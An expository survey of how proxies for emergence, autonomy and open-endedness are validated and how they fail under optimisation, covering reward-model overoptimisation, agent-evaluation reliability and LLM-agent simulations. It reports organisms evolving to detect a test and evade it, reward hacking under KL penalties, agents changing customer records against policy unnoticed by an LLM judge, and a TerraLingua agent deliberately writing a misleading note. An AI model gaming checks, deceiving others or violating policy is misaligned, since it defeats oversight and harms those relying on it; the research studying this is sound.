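Combining several measures works well against noise. If four measures have independent errors, each with the same variance as the goal, averaging them cuts the error variance to a quarter, and the expected value of the goal rises from 50% to 80% of the score. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which combining reward models, or scoring answers pessimistically, reduced the harm from overoptimisation.

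Averaging measures helps much less if they share a degenerate optimum. A clock with many phases gets the same high score on statistical complexity, effective information and A*, the measure of self-prediction, so averaging the three doesn't lower its score. Combining measures that fail in different cases and requiring a system to do well on each is better, as Cisneros and colleagues did when they required compressed length to grow as well. But Manheim and Garrabrant expect sets of metrics to behave similarly to single ones, and a strong search may still find a system that satisfies every condition in an unwanted way.

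Another remedy is to optimise less. Developers often penalise a model for moving far from the original language model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this worked like stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, although they warn that the result may depend on their settings. Kwa and colleagues prove that, if the error is heavy-tailed, some policies can keep such a penalty small and get an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model.

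It is also hard to know when to stop optimising. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a principled limit on optimisation. The first claim is too strong for settings like that of Gao and colleagues, who could predict the peak for reward models of different sizes, though only because they had a gold score to fit. The argument is more convincing for a search for open-endedness, which has no such score. Maier and colleagues also treat the strong outcome as the plausible default, but this goes beyond the theorems, whose results range from benign to strong depending on the assumptions.

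A search for automata could optimise less by inspecting a random sample from the top few per cent instead of only the highest-scoring automaton. The Game of Life was in the top 5% on ASAL's score, so such a sample could include it, but a search for the maximum would miss it.

In theory, changing the measure during the search reduces extremal failure. Gao and colleagues calculate that if developers cover the same total distance in k stages, training a new reward model on fresh labels at each stage, the final gold score rises by βd log k, provided that α and β stay the same. The loss from regressional failure does not change. Gao and colleagues did not test this calculation, and Krcah's jumping creatures show that a new measure can bring a new fault.

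A held-out measure, which plays no part in selection, can show how much selection has inflated the winner's score. In the earlier example with 1,000 candidates, the winner scored 4.58 on average. A second measure with an independent error would give it 2.29 on average, which is its true value. Once the second measure is also used for selection, it no longer gives an unbiased estimate.

Lehman and colleagues report an experiment in which Charles Ofria tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving faster reproduction. After every mutation, he measured the mutant's reproduction speed in a separate test environment and removed it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds still rose, because the test always used the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received them. When he varied the inputs, organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped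 them up, so some passed the test by chance. He finally succeeded by tracking speeds along each line of descent.

### An experiment that could settle it

The family of rules that includes the Game of Life would be a good place to compare the two sides, because ASAL and Multi-Scale Path Divergence have already scored all 262,144 rules in it. When every rule has a score, the highest-scoring rules can be found without a search that might get stuck, so any failure among them must come from the measure.

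Independent judgments are still missing. Researchers could take videos of rules from many positions in each ranking, such as around 100,000th, 10,000th, 1,000th and 100th, as well as the top ten, and mix them with videos of random rules. People who don't know the scores would then rate them. The measure would still track its target under optimisation in this family of rules if the ratings kept rising all the way to the top, but not if they peaked and then fell, as the gold scores did for reward models.

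A second stage would use neural cellular automata, which are too numerous to score one by one. The researchers would give the formula, the image model and novelty search the same computing time and have people rate the results in the same way. If a measure did well in the small family but its search produced only low scores in the large one, that would support Lehman and Stanley's claim that objectives mislead on the way to the goal. If the search reached very high scores but people found the results dull, the measure itself would be at fault. Novelty search would have to pass the same test, since its behaviour descriptor is also a proxy.

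## How a measure can be checked when the property has no agreed definition

Comparing ASAL with Multi-Scale Path Divergence would require people's ratings, because nobody has an independent way to measure how complex or open-ended a rule is. An engineer can check a new thermometer against an old one, but emergence and autonomy have no established measure to check against. People who propose rival proxies therefore disagree about what would count as a reason to prefer one.

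### Seven criteria

Researchers usually defend a measure by appealing to one or more of these criteria:

- It is zero for both perfect order and pure noise.
- Irrelevant changes of description leave it unchanged.
- People can compute it from the data they have.
- Its values mean the same thing in different systems.
- It responds to differences that are already known.
- It agrees with human judgement.
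- A search can't maximise it cheaply.

The requirement that order and noise both score low is easy to meet by construction. *Multi-Agent Modeling of Dynamical Systems* (2016) uses a complexity score that is 0 for ordered networks, 0 for chaotic ones and 1 for those in between. Any measure of disorder, x, that runs from 0 to 1 can be turned into such a score with the formula 4x(1 − x). But if each cell in a row is live 11% of the time, independently of the others, the row's entropy is about 0.5 bits per cell, and the formula gives it the maximum score of 1 although it is only noise. Statistical complexity correctly gives it zero. Scoring the two extremes correctly is therefore weak evidence that a measure works for the systems in between, which are supposed to be the interesting ones.

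Changes of description are a problem for measures of how much information a system's past gives about its future. Martius and Olbrich (2015), in *Quantifying Emergent Behavior of Autonomous Robots*, point out that when a system's states are continuous, such measures depend on how finely the states are observed. For a system without randomness, they grow without limit as the resolution improves. Martius and Olbrich split one of these measures into a part that depends on resolution and a part that doesn't. Deciding which changes of description are irrelevant is harder. Switching from centimetres to inches clearly is, but causal emergence compares a coarse description with a detailed one, so a measure of it has to depend on the description.

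Requiring a measure to be computable rules out some attractive ideas, such as sophistication, and some measures that look practical. In *Measuring Integrated Information*, Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018) compare six measures inspired by or related to Φ. They know of no way to compute three of them on continuous data with an arbitrary distribution.

Measurements are comparable less often than they seem to be, and neither the complexity counts in MODES nor the hours on METR's chart are fully comparable. Taking a ratio doesn't necessarily solve this. *Multi-Agent Modeling of Dynamical Systems* also measures autopoiesis, a system's production of itself, by dividing the system's complexity by that of its environment. In tests with a network of 32 nodes coupled to one of 96, an ordered network in chaotic surroundings scored 3.41 on average, while a network poised between order and chaos, in ordered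 surroundings, scored 2.50. The chaotic surroundings have almost no complexity by this measure, so dividing by their complexity can make even a simple system look highly autonomous.

Writing down requirements in advance helps expose such faults. *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis* (2013) requires a measure of autopoiesis to be zero if the environment produces all of a system's information. A system that merely copies its environment is as complex as the environment, so the ratio of their complexities gives it a score of 1 instead of the required 0.

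Dolson and colleagues relied on known differences when they tested MODES on systems they already understood. This is good practice, but a measure can pass such a test by responding to something that happens to accompany the difference. Agreement with human judgement is the most direct criterion, and Ingel and colleagues use it when they report that their autonomy measures matched an intuitive understanding of autonomy. But if a measure is rejected whenever it disagrees with human judgement, it can never be used to correct that judgement. For example, the ten lights with a nearly constant parity look random to any observer. If a theory of emergence identifies something in them, either the theory is wrong or it has picked out something people can't see.

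Few of the proxies resist cheap maximisation, though one that fails this test, such as compressed length, can still be useful as a description.

### Fine descriptions need more data

These criteria can also conflict. In a noisy system, the mutual information between one reading and the next levels off as the sensor's scale gets finer, so only the value at fine resolution doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. But that value is also the hardest to compute from a limited recording.

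Suppose a sensor produces pure noise, so the true mutual information is zero, and someone estimates it by counting 10,000 pairs of successive readings:

| Values the sensor can show | Possible pairs | Estimated mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | below 0.001 bits |
| 1,024 | about a million | about 6.6 bits |

With the fine scale, nearly every observed pair occurs only once, so each reading seems to predict the next one well. The coarse scale avoids this error but could miss real structure. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing the result with shuffled data, as Riedl did, or by using better estimators, but they still have to accept some dependence on scale or collect far more data.

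### Construct validity

Psychologists have long had a similar problem with constructs like anxiety. They assess a measure's *construct validity*, the degree to which it captures the construct it is named after. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) applies their standards to the evaluation of AI agents and sets out the main kinds of evidence for construct validity. A questionnaire about anxiety illustrates them.

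- *Content* evidence concerns coverage. The questions should ask about worry, physical symptoms and avoidance, not just about sleep.
- *Criterion* evidence compares the score with an outside standard, such as a clinician's diagnosis now or the need for treatment later.
- *Convergent* evidence is a correlation with other measures of anxiety, preferably ones that work differently.
- *Discriminant* evidence is the lack of a correlation with things that are supposed to be separate, such as a person's reading ability.

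Checking a measure of anxiety this way requires some expectations about what anxiety should and shouldn't go along with, but not a finished definition. People who can't agree on any such expectations for emergence can't validate a measure of it, whatever statistics they use.

### One measure of autonomy, from start to finish

The measure A is a good candidate for this kind of check. It is how much a system's present state adds to a prediction of its next state when the environment's history is already known. Albantakis computed it alongside many other measures on the same set of simulated agents. She ran 50 evolutionary searches on each of three versions of the task, two of which rewarded memory, and kept the 97 agents that completed every path. The agents had at most four hidden units but were wired quite differently, so she could compare agents that did the same thing by different means.

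**Content.** Albantakis distinguishes three aspects of autonomy: how far a system determines its own states, whether it forms a unit separate from its environment, and whether its actions come from its own mechanisms. The measure A mainly concerns the first. She also cites Boden, who asks whether a system generated its own mechanisms and whether it can modify them, neither of which A measures.

A can't be checked directly against a criterion, because no accepted measurement of autonomy exists. The nearest substitute is to check it against a known difference between tasks, and A passes, since it was higher where memory was useful. The evidence would be stronger if A correctly predicted, for example, how well an agent copes with scrambled sensors. Ingel and colleagues ran perturbation experiments to see how much agents relied on the environment and on their own state, and report some evidence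 that the measures are useful in practice.

Convergent validity is the degree to which a measure agrees with other measures of the same property. The autonomy measure A had a correlation of 0.85 with A*, which ignores the environment, and 0.70 with a causal version of A that sets the agent's states by hand. These correlations overstate the agreement because the formulas are similar. A also hardly varied among agents on the same task, so the correlations must come mostly from differences between tasks. A better test uses a measure built differently, such as the share of an agent's actions that its hidden units cause. That measure did not correlate with any of the other proposed measures of autonomy.

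**Discriminant validity.** In agents without randomness, A reduces to the entropy of the agent's internal state given its recent sensor readings. Any internal variety that those readings don't explain therefore raises the score, whether or not the agent uses it. A* is even harder to distinguish from plain entropy, with a correlation of 0.99. Albantakis concludes that A seems to reflect what the task demands more than how a particular agent works.

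So A has reasonable support, at least in these simulations, as a measure of how much a task makes an agent remember, but the support for calling it autonomy is much weaker.

### How seldom researchers provide such evidence

Albantakis's comparison is unusual. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. The correction matters because two graders who each randomly mark 95% of runs as failures will agree about 90% of the time. Caban and three AI models coded the papers independently and agreed closely on which statistic each paper reported.

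Caban's broader claim is that about 80% of the papers used a mismatched, incomplete or missing statistic. This is less secure because the four raters' estimates ranged from 61% to 84%. Five of the papers also did no rating of their own, so they had no agreement to report. He chose the sample to cover different kinds of failure, so the percentages shouldn't be taken as estimates for the whole field.

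Some benchmarks don't need a second rater because a fixed rule marks the answers, but a consistent rule can still be wrong. Caban cites a benchmark on which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. Leaving out a topic can be just as serious. He also cites an analysis of nearly 195,000 benchmark questions that found none about evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

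Consistency is also poor evidence of validity when the judge is a language model. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested agents on 2,160 customer-service requests. A language model that judged the same conversation twice gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of conversations. Human annotators confirmed 11 cases in which an agent changed a customer's record against company policy, and the judge passed at least ten of them. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one happened. The rule relied on the benchmark to specify whether a change was called for, which a company with real customers wouldn't have. Still, people could tell that the judge was wrong because there was a fact about each record to check.

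For many properties of AI systems there is no such fact to consult. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, left criterion validity out of their assessment because no gold standard exists for the properties they studied. They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties, including agency, strategic deception and self-preservation. Three of them independently rated each study on three questions:

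| Kind of validity | What the raters asked |
|---|---|
| Construct | Does the study define the property, agree with other measures of it and separate it from similar ones? |
| Content | Does it cover the important aspects without letting unrelated factors influence the result? |
| External | Would the result hold for other models and in realistic conditions? |

Each answer was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided. If any answer was "insufficient", the study's evidence was rated speculative. The highest rating required "reasonable" for at least two of the three answers.

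No study was rated highly on external validity, and the evidence for agency, which in this review includes autonomy, was rated "weakly plausible". That label describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The rubric makes disagreements easy to locate but can't remove them. For situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances), stricter scoring would have changed the verdict from "weakly implausible" to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could have changed it to "weakly plausible". The rule about a single "insufficient" also discards information, as Uuk and colleagues acknowledge, because a positive result from an artificial test gets the same label as no evidence.

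By these rules, Albantakis's results would probably count as speculative evidence about autonomy in general, because agents with four hidden units are a very narrow sample.

### Whether measures of one property agree

If several independent proxies for a property ranked systems in the same order, that would be good evidence for all of them. Causal emergence is the most favourable case. Yuan and colleagues describe work by Comolatti and Hoel, who replaced effective information with other measures of causation, from fields as different as philosophy and genetics, and found causal emergence with several of them, so the result doesn't depend on one formula. The evidence would be stronger if the measures were known to be independent, since formulas that all give high scores to reliable causes will tend to rank the same coarse descriptions highly.

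Measures of integrated information agree much less. Mediano and colleagues start with a system of two nodes, in which each node's next value is 0.4 times the sum of both present values, plus random noise. They vary how strongly the noise in one node is correlated with the noise in the other. Working through their formulas for four of the measures gives these values in bits:

| Measure | Independent noise | Noise with a correlation of 0.9 |
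|---|---|---|
| Whole minus sum: what the pair predicts about its future, minus what each node predicts about its own | 0.12 | −0.65 |
| Stochastic interaction: the extra uncertainty about the past from treating the nodes separately | 0.30 | 1.24 |
| Integrated synergy: what the pair predicts beyond the better single node | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Causal density: the average flow of information from one node to the other | 0.15 | 0.02 |

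The connections are the same in both columns, and the pair carries the same total information about its future, 0.74 bits. Yet one measure becomes negative, one quadruples and two fall almost to zero. These changes come from the formulas. The whole-minus-sum measure has the same fault as the Ψ shortcut, in that it subtracts shared information more than once. Stochastic interaction adds in the correlation between the nodes at a single moment, which here comes largely from the noise.

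On networks of eight nodes, Mediano and colleagues found that no two of their six measures agreed consistently across all the analyses. *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (2021) explains why more data wouldn't resolve the disagreement. It works out whether three measures of integrated information, and causal density, would each be positive, zero or negative in a system with only one kind of information flow. The results differ, which shows that the measures combine different effects rather than approximate one quantity. Choosing a measure is therefore partly a choice of what "integration" means.

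### Novelty, complexity and adaptation in DISHTINY

Open-endedness raises the same question, because researchers often describe it as the continuing production of novelty, complexity and adaptation together. In *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System*, Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria (2024) measured the three separately in DISHTINY, a simulation in which cells on a grid collect resources, reproduce and can form groups with their relatives. Medium-sized groups collect more per cell.

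The team followed one lineage through 101 three-hour runs, seeding each with the population from the run before. After each run, they examined the most common genome in several ways.

- For novelty, they watched videos of how its groups grew and sorted the shapes into ten types.
- For adaptation, they had it compete 20 times against the population from the previous run.
- For complexity, they counted the instructions whose removal changed its success in competition, a count much like the one in MODES.
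- As a second measure of complexity, they counted the signals, sensor readings and outputs that its cells used to good effect.

For the last count, the team gave one of the cell's processors the input meant for another and checked whether the cell did worse. Switching the signal off would have proved little, because a cell might depend on receiving some signal without using the information in it.

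The measures often changed independently of one another. Between runs 11 and 12, the number of important instructions rose from 11 to 27 while the shape stayed the same. When one new shape appeared, the number of important instructions fell from more than 30 to fewer than 10. A later specimen of that shape was significantly fitter than its predecessors despite its simplicity. Of 100 tests of adaptation, 57 showed a gain, 23 showed no clear change and 20 showed a loss.

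The two measures of complexity also contradicted each other:

| Specimen | Important instructions | Interactions that mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Run 14 | 43 | 6 |
| Run 15 | 31 | 17 |

Anyone comparing the two organisms would get opposite answers about which is more complex, depending on which kind of complexity they measured. The second specimen probably did not descend from the first, so this isn't a case of evolution trading one kind for the other.

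Even the results for adaptation depended on how the team tested it. A second, unrelated strain lived alongside the lineage throughout. In four of the runs, the lineage's whole population did worse than its predecessor when the two competed without the other strain, but better when that strain was present. If the team had tested only without the other strain, it would have recorded these improvements as declines.

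The evidence comes from a single lineage, which the team chose from 40 populations for its unusual shape, and they judged novelty by eye. The simulation also slowed down over time, which may have made the later tests less sensitive. The study therefore can't establish how often novelty, complexity and adaptation diverge, but it does show that they can, so it is unsafe to use one as a proxy for the others without checking.

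### The thermometer as a counterexample

Researchers can demand too much validation. People were using thermometers in the seventeenth century, about two hundred years before physicists explained temperature by the motion of molecules. If they had insisted on a definition first, they might never have collected the observations that led to one. The instrument and the definition improved together. Better thermometers revealed regularities, which people then used to judge which thermometers to trust. On this view, researchers should keep computing imperfect measures of emergence and autonomy while the definitions are still being worked out.

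The comparison with thermometry is encouraging, but several things allowed thermometry to improve. The first was that melting ice and boiling water gave people in different places the same fixed points to start from. Complexity has agreed examples only at the bottom of the scale, such as a blank grid and a fair coin.

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to judge computer models of the brain without first defining what makes a model brain-like. It starts from the brain as the one example of intelligence that everyone accepts. Researchers measure how much brain activity differs between individuals, and a model passes if it differs from those individuals no more than they differ from one another. By this standard, some models of the macaque visual system reach about 90% of the similarity between animals, while models of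 a frontal region fall far short.

Researchers using this method must still choose a similarity measure, and with only a few animals a statistical test could easily miss a real difference. The method would also be hard to apply to open-endedness, because we know of only one biosphere and so have no natural variation to compare with. It is more promising for autonomy, since researchers could score many animals of the same species and see how much the results vary.

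Thermometers of different designs also had to agree between the fixed points. Alcohol and mercury expand slightly differently, so thermometers that match at two temperatures can differ in between. Gas thermometers agreed with one another much better, which was a reason to prefer them even before anyone had a theory of why. The same check can be applied to measures of integrated information, which don't yet agree even on a system of two nodes.

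Temperature was also useful because it predicted other things, such as which way heat would flow and how much a gas would expand. A few of the proxies have begun to do this. Akhtyrchenko and colleagues linked heterogeneity to the variety of a system's possible futures, and Pigozzi and Levin used emergence to predict a network's final reward. Such results are probably the best available reason to prefer one proxy to another, because predictions can fail and don't depend on anyone's intuition about what a word like "emergence" means.

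Finally, AI developers train their systems to do well on published tests, whereas the weather didn't change when people started to measure it. A measure of autonomy could therefore become unreliable through Goodhart's law while researchers are still working out what autonomy is.

When two measures disagree, they may be measuring different quantities that are both useful. In the eighteenth century, experimenters found that equal masses of different substances need different amounts of heat for the same rise in temperature. They concluded that heat and temperature were separate quantities, and both proved useful. The two counts of complexity in DISHTINY might also both be worth keeping, if each predicts something the other doesn't.

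## What the measures leave out, and whether one number could contain it

Empowerment counts options that nobody wants, and time horizons exclude most work that calls for judgment. Every proxy seems to leave something out, and researchers disagree about why. Some treat each omission as a gap that a better measure will fill. Others think omissions are unavoidable, because anyone who chooses a measure in advance also has to decide in advance what can happen.

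Taylor (2020) reports in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (For the Sake of Open-Endedness)* that Arend Hintze presented a simple evolving system in 2019 and claimed it met every proposed requirement for open-endedness. Hintze concluded that researchers should define complexity and diversity properly and stop pursuing open-endedness for its own sake. Taylor supports the search for precise definitions but defends open-endedness as a goal. Hintze's result also supports another conclusion: if his system meets every requirement and few people would call it open-ended, the requirements probably left something out.

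### Three kinds of novelty

The most careful argument for the second position comes from Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016), in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*. They start from the idea that nobody can recognise novelty without a *model* of the system, which is a description of what it contains and how it can change. People write models using a *meta-model*, the set of concepts available to them, much as a map depends on its key. Novelty can then be of three kinds, illustrated here with a dish of bacteria:

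| Kind | What has to change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | A value within the model | Strain A grows from 1,000 cells to 2,000 |
| Innovation | The model | A new strain appears and needs a count of its own |
| Emergence | The meta-model | Cells form bodies that reproduce as wholes, so the model needs individuals made of other individuals |

A fixed list of variables can capture changes in those variables, but not the appearance of something new. For example, a program might record only the number of cells in strains A and B in a dish. If a third strain, C, began eating the same food, those numbers might change, but nothing in the record would indicate that C exists.

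Banzhaf and colleagues call a system open-ended only if it can keep producing innovation or emergence. Variation doesn't count, because every changing system has it. For example, a car's parts move, but their number and kinds stay the same.

Whether an event counts as variation, innovation or emergence depends on the researcher's model. An extinction is variation if the researcher keeps the species in the model with a population of zero, and innovation if the species is removed. The first multicellular body counts as emergence, but the next new type of body is only an innovation, because the model already includes the concept of a multicellular body. A researcher who starts with a richer set of concepts will therefore find less emergence in the same history.

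This weakens the claim that omissions are unavoidable. Someone who notices multicellular bodies can extend the model and reanalyze the old recordings using the new categories. Banzhaf and colleagues suggest that existing measures, such as evolutionary activity, could count each kind of novelty separately once somebody has sorted the events. A measure fixed at the start can't do this sorting. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) adopts the three kinds of novelty as its definition of open-endedness, but its method aims to promote only variation and innovation.

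*Modelling and measuring open-endedness* (Stepney, 2021) extends the argument to definitions of open-endedness. Stepney, who also worked on the 2016 classification, applies a simple model of open-endedness to itself and finds that the concept expands. A definition is a model too, so people can revise it. Adding a fifth metric to the four in MODES would be an innovation in this sense. A form of open-endedness that nobody could describe in terms of genomes and organisms would require new concepts, and a test written today would miss it. This is a reason to treat any test as provisional, but it isn't evidence that a system has already gone beyond what a test can detect. Stepney says that nobody has yet built an open-ended system.

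In *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (2024), the economists Devereaux and Koppl argue that an observer inside an open-ended system can never have a complete and correct description of it, because new possibilities keep making old theories obsolete. Their argument fits an investor in an economy or a biologist in a biosphere. It applies less clearly to someone who runs a simulation from outside and can record every state and repeat the run.

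### An ecology of language models

*TerraLingua* (2026) argues against measuring populations of AI agents along fixed dimensions. It objects that most definitions of open-endedness require researchers to specify in advance what to track, although open-ended systems produce novelty along dimensions nobody can fully anticipate.

Its world is a 50-by-50 grid that starts with 20 agents. Each agent runs on an open language model with 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Agents need food, live for at most 100 steps and can reproduce. They can also leave written notes, called *artifacts*, that other agents can read, edit or destroy. A run lasts up to 3,000 steps but ends early if the population dies out.

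The team used other language models, which it calls the AI Anthropologist, to analyse the logs after each run. These models tag behaviours such as cooperation and aggression, write summaries, and trace which earlier artifacts influenced each new one. They also score each new artifact's novelty from 0 to 5 against all earlier ones. The agents never receive these judgments, so they can't learn to exploit them.

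The team also measured how long populations lasted and how much they wrote. It ran eight conditions five times each, and these are the averages for six of them:

| Condition | Steps before the run ended | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Core: scarce food, short memory, little guidance | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| Creative: agents told to be creative | 108 | 9.62 |
| No motivation: agents told only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.33 |
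| Long memory: agents see the last 20 steps | 755 | 2.84 |
| Abundance: plentiful food and long memory | 419 | 3.70 |
| Inert: agents can't perceive artifacts | 2,251 | 3.29 |

Agents told to be creative wrote the most, but they neglected to look for food and soon died out. The team concludes that the core condition best balances survival and output. With only five runs per condition, small differences, such as 1,671 versus 1,590 steps, mean little.

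The method only partly avoids fixed dimensions. The team chose its tags and scales after looking at early runs, which is better than choosing them before anyone has seen the system, but then kept them fixed for the rest. A kind of behaviour that the tags don't cover could appear only in the written summaries. The novelty scores also come from language models, and Sternlicht and colleagues found that such models' judgements can change when the question is reworded.

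### What undecidability does and doesn't prove

In *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2018) prove that a certain kind of open-ended growth in complexity requires undecidability. A question is *undecidable* if no program can answer it correctly in every case, as with the halting problem.

The proof relies on several definitions and assumptions:

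- The system is deterministic, a program can compute its rule, and it has infinitely many possible states.
- The system is *adapted* at a given time if a short program can work out the environment from the system's state. It has to be adapted infinitely often.
- The measure of complexity gives random strings a low score. The proof covers sophistication, a more stable version of it, and a version of logical depth.
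- In *strong open-ended evolution*, complexity keeps reaching new heights and never falls back much. The second condition excludes a program that simply counts upwards. Such a program eventually produces every string, including very complex ones, but keeps returning to simple ones.

If the adapted states show strong open-ended evolution, no program can list the times at which they occur, or even an infinite subset of those times.

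The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a program could take a number i and return the i-th adapted time. The program and i would then form a two-part description of that time. Sophistication counts only the part that describes structure, here the program, which is the same for every i. For infinitely many values of i, the sophistication of the adapted time can therefore grow no faster than the logarithm of the logarithm of i. Going from the millionth adapted time to the trillionth raises that double logarithm (in base 2) by only 1. Since the rule links each time to a state, the complexity of those states hardly grows either, which contradicts the assumption.

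Undecidability is necessary here but not sufficient, so an unpredictable system can still be dull. The theorem also doesn't cover a deterministic simulation on a real computer, because finite memory means the simulation must eventually repeat itself. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for all suitable measures of complexity. They have not proved it for Bennett's original logical depth, and they acknowledge that one of his methods for producing deep strings seems to contradict the conjecture.

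The paper's example of a system with strong open-ended evolution is based on a model by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, in which programs evolve to produce ever larger numbers. Running the system would require solving the halting problem, so it isn't one of the computable systems the theorem covers. The example therefore doesn't show that a computable system can meet the definition.

The theorem also does little to support the idea that fixed measures must leave something out. It concerns whether a program can identify the adapted times in advance, and people can still run a system and observe it. The proof assumes that one number can represent what matters, because strong open-ended evolution is defined by the growth of a single number.

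### Four things that keep going missing

A stronger reason for doubt is that measures built for quite different purposes tend to leave out the same things.

One omission is *function*, what a part does for the whole. In TerraLingua, an agent left a note called FoodWarning1, which warned that food was sparse in the south. According to its recorded reasoning, the agent wrote the note to mislead the others and keep the way clear for itself. The note adds one to a count of artifacts, and its novelty score depends on how it differs from earlier notes, but neither measure shows that it is a trick. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) treats a part as functional if its activity helps to maintain the organisation that makes the activity possible. A heart, for example, keeps alive the body that keeps it beating. Researchers can test for function by disrupting a part and seeing what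 the system loses, as Moreno and colleagues did with the signals between cells in DISHTINY. This is probably the easiest omission to repair, if people agree on what counts as a loss.

No measure based on mutual information captures what the information means to the system itself. Tree rings carry information about past rainfall, but the tree doesn't use it. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, deliberately left meaning aside because he was working on how to transmit messages accurately.

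MODES has no metric for *new kinds of individual*, and Stepney and Beslon point out that simulations often hard-code individuals instead of letting them emerge. It can also be unclear whether something is an individual at all. Banzhaf and colleagues give the example of a storm, which an atmospheric modeller treats as a pattern in the air. Once the storm meets the legal definition of a hurricane, the government treats it as a named entity and releases money for reconstruction, which people may spend on dykes and canals.

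Even a perfect detector of new individuals would soon have nothing new to detect, because a simulation has a limited number of parts. If each individual consists of ten individuals from the level below, one at the sixth level needs a million basic parts. A simulation with a million parts can hold only one, and selection can't work without competitors. Banzhaf and colleagues therefore distinguish systems that are open-ended in theory from those that produce enough novelty in practice.

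The measures also leave out *norms that a system sets for itself*. A thermostat and a cell both return to a stable state after a disturbance, but a person chose the thermostat's target temperature, while the cell's targets come from what it needs to stay alive. López-Díaz and Gershenson object that theories which equate agency with stability can't distinguish the two. Task success scores leave out these norms too, because whoever writes the task defines success.

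In one TerraLingua run, agents wrote some artifacts that ordered all agents to report to a command hub, others that declared such mandates outdated, and a later one that threatened destruction for unauthorised collaboration. A preset score for cooperation would need a rule about whether obedience or resistance counts as cooperative. These norms may not be the agents' own, since their language model learned from human writing, which contains many orders and manifestos.

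### Counting only the information that helps a system last

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, try to put meaning back into information theory. They define *semantic information* as the information a system has about its environment that it needs in order to keep existing. The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the world into a system and its environment, and choose a period of time.
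2. Measure the system's *viability* at the end of the period. They use the negative of its entropy, because a living thing stays within a narrow range of states and a decayed one could be in a vast number of them.
3. Scramble the correlations between the system and the environment, and measure viability again. The difference is the value of the information.
4. Find the smallest amount of information that would have preserved the original viability. That amount is the semantic information.

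Moving rocks to different fields does not change how quickly they crumble, so the information in a rock has almost no value. Moving a hurricane to another stretch of warm ocean makes little difference to it within an hour. But a bird that has stored food for the winter is more likely to die if it is moved to an unfamiliar forest, because it can't find the food. Information can also have negative value, as it does for a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it.

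Suppose the bird's memory holds 3 bits about which of eight trees contains its food and 2 bits about the weather when it hid the food. If it has time to search only one tree, it needs all 3 bits about the trees and none about the weather. Its semantic information is 3 bits, and its *semantic efficiency*, the share of its information that it needs, is 3/5. If it has time to search four trees, it needs to know only which half of the forest contains the food, so its semantic information falls to 1 bit.

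The measure gives low scores to some of the trivial systems that scored highest on measures of autonomy. A clock that runs by itself scores zero because it carries no information about its surroundings. A slave clock carries information about its master clock, but it also scores zero because it doesn't need that information to survive.

Semantic information still has a degenerate optimum. A device could store a random 1,000-bit code and shatter unless the code matched a copy kept elsewhere. It would need every bit in order to survive, so it would have 1,000 bits of semantic information, far more than the bird, but few people would call it an agent.

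Equating meaning with survival also gives odd results for living things. A Pacific salmon uses information about its home river to return there, spawn and die. Using that information shortens the salmon's life, so the information could have negative value over a period that includes the journey. Under a rival theory in biology, it would count as meaningful because natural selection favoured ancestors that used it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert reject that theory for their purposes because it depends on a system's history and doesn't apply to things that never evolved.

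"Semantic information, autonomous agency and non-equilibrium statistical physics" tries to derive meaning from the system itself, not from a goal assigned by an observer. But the researcher still chooses the boundary, the period, the starting conditions, the measure of viability and the way of scrambling. The paper suggests choosing the first three to maximise semantic information, which might also locate agents automatically. Semantic information would then become the objective of a search, which might well find self-destructing devices.

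### A profile instead of a score

López-Díaz and Gershenson propose several measures instead of one. They start by separating four properties that people often confuse:

| Property | Rough meaning |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | The system keeps rebuilding the structures that hold it together, as a cell rebuilds its membrane |
| Goal-directedness | It tends to maintain the conditions it needs to survive |
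| Agency | It anticipates possible futures and adjusts how it deals with its surroundings |
| Open-endedness | It remakes what it can sense, what it can do and what counts as doing well |

Their provisional profile has six signs to look for. The first is *semantic closure*, in which a system's symbols help to build the machinery that interprets them, as DNA does in a cell. The others are, roughly:

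- how sensing and acting complement each other
- whether the system acts on what it anticipates
- whether it changes what its surroundings allow it to do
- whether it can keep forming new symbolic structures
- whether survival corrects the skills it learns

They arrange types of organisation in a *partial order*, in which one type ranks above another only if it has all the other's relations between parts, plus more. Suppose one system can repair itself and sense its surroundings, while another can repair itself and reproduce. Neither includes everything in the other, so the order leaves them unranked. A single score would impose a ranking or a tie that the theory doesn't contain, because given any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.

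One objection is that a profile is just several proxies, each with the usual faults. An automatic door that opens shortly before each scheduled train would get full marks on a crude test of anticipation, because it acts on what is about to happen. López-Díaz and Gershenson would answer that the anticipation has to come from the system's own organisation, but this would require a way to measure where the anticipation comes from. The six signs are also a list fixed in advance, so Banzhaf and colleagues' argument applies to the profile too.

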